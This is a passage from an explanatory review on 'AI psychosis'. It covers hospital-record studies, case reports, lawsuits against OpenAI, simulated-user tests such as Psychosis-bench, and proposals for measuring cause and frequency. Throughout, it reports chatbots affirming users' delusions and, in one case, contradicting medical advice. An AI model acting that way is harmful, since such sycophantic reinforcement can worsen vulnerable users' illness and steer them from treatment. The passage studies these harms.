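Hospital records provide a larger and less selective sample. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, they identified 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis, or 0.013 per cent of everyone whose records they searched.

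In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms that were already present. It seemed to have triggered symptoms in someone who had been healthy in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had used AI without apparent harm. People may be especially vulnerable at this stage. But clinicians may also ask more about recent events when someone first becomes ill, which would make them more likely to discover chatbot use.

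The true number of cases is probably higher, since cases were counted only if a clinician learned of the chatbot use and recorded it. The rate's similarity to OpenAI's figures means little because the percentages have different denominators, although Bergson and colleagues say that their rate "converges" with those figures. OpenAI's 0.01 per cent is a share of messages and its 0.07 per cent is a share of weekly users. The hospital's 0.013 per cent is a share of patients over more than three years, including many who may never have used a chatbot.

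Case reports give more detail about possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. She asked it whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself, and she kept using it through another sleepless night. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Lack of sleep and drugs can each cause psychosis without a chatbot, but a chatbot that talks someone out of treatment could make an illness worse whatever its cause.

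Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. A court may examine one person's history much more closely than a researcher can, but the claims remain allegations until it rules.

News reports are even more selective. Hudon and other researchers reviewed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises and reported in Stuff (2026) that the coverage focused heavily on suicide and hospitalisation. Someone who loses sleep over a chatbot for a month and then recovers is unlikely to make the news.

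### Tests with simulated users

*Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) describes Psychosis-bench, which tests chatbots on the same 16 simulated conversations with a user who becomes increasingly delusional. It measures whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps with a harmful request or takes a step to protect the user. All the models tested failed at least some of the time, and they did worse when the user expressed the delusion subtly. Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, so at least some of the failures are avoidable.

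Other psychiatrists gave versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. The free version was the most likely to affirm disturbed thinking, according to The Washington Times (2026). Psychiatric News quotes the researchers' conclusion that every version gave inappropriate or partly appropriate replies at an unacceptable rate. Rates from tests built from difficult prompts, including this one, do not apply to ordinary use.

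A test based on single statements can also miss problems that develop over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people tend to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so researchers should follow the whole course of a conversation. OpenAI has said that its safeguards in long conversations needed to improve. It later reported that its newest models gave reliable replies more than 95 per cent of the time in a set of difficult long conversations. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions.

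Diel and colleagues point out that these tests usually start with an empty chat, while a real user may have months of history that affects the replies. The invented messages may not resemble what people with delusions write. Simulations can therefore show which models need fixing, but not how many people the faults have harmed.

### How to establish cause and frequency

Research on whether chatbots cause psychosis has hardly begun. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on possible mental health harms, but only seven focused on AI psychosis. Six of these were theoretical, and the seventh described Psychosis-bench. They found no research on whether sycophantic replies worsen users' symptoms.

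When chatbot use and mental health problems occur together, researchers can mistake which led to the other. In a study of 3,843 adolescents by Huang and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This doesn't settle the question for psychosis, but it shows why researchers need to know whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

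Linking chat logs to medical records could help establish the order of events. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by researchers there and at Stanford to compare patients' chats with their psychiatric history and treatment. The researchers could check whether delusions appeared in a patient's messages before the chatbot began to endorse them. They could also compare each patient's chatbot use in the weeks before an episode with their use in healthier months, which would rule out differences between people as an explanation. Heavier use before an episode could still be an early symptom, since someone who can't sleep has more time to chat.

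Researchers need data from companies to estimate how often conversations go badly wrong. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology told Clegg that developers should not "grade their own homework". Outside researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations to calculate a rate and to check how many cases the company's classifier had missed.

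The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. This rule can be hard to apply when nobody knows whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the operator was good at noticing those who were.

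Incident reports, like case reports, lack a comparison group. A company could provide one when it introduces a safeguard, such as better detection of delusions in long conversations. If it had to release the safeguard gradually anyway, it could choose at random which users received it first. Researchers could then compare psychiatric emergencies in the two groups, using the medical records of people who had agreed to share them. A study of such rare events might need 235,000 people per group, whom a company with hundreds of millions of users could more easily recruit. The hardest part would be getting consent from people at risk of psychosis, some of whom may already distrust the company or their doctors.
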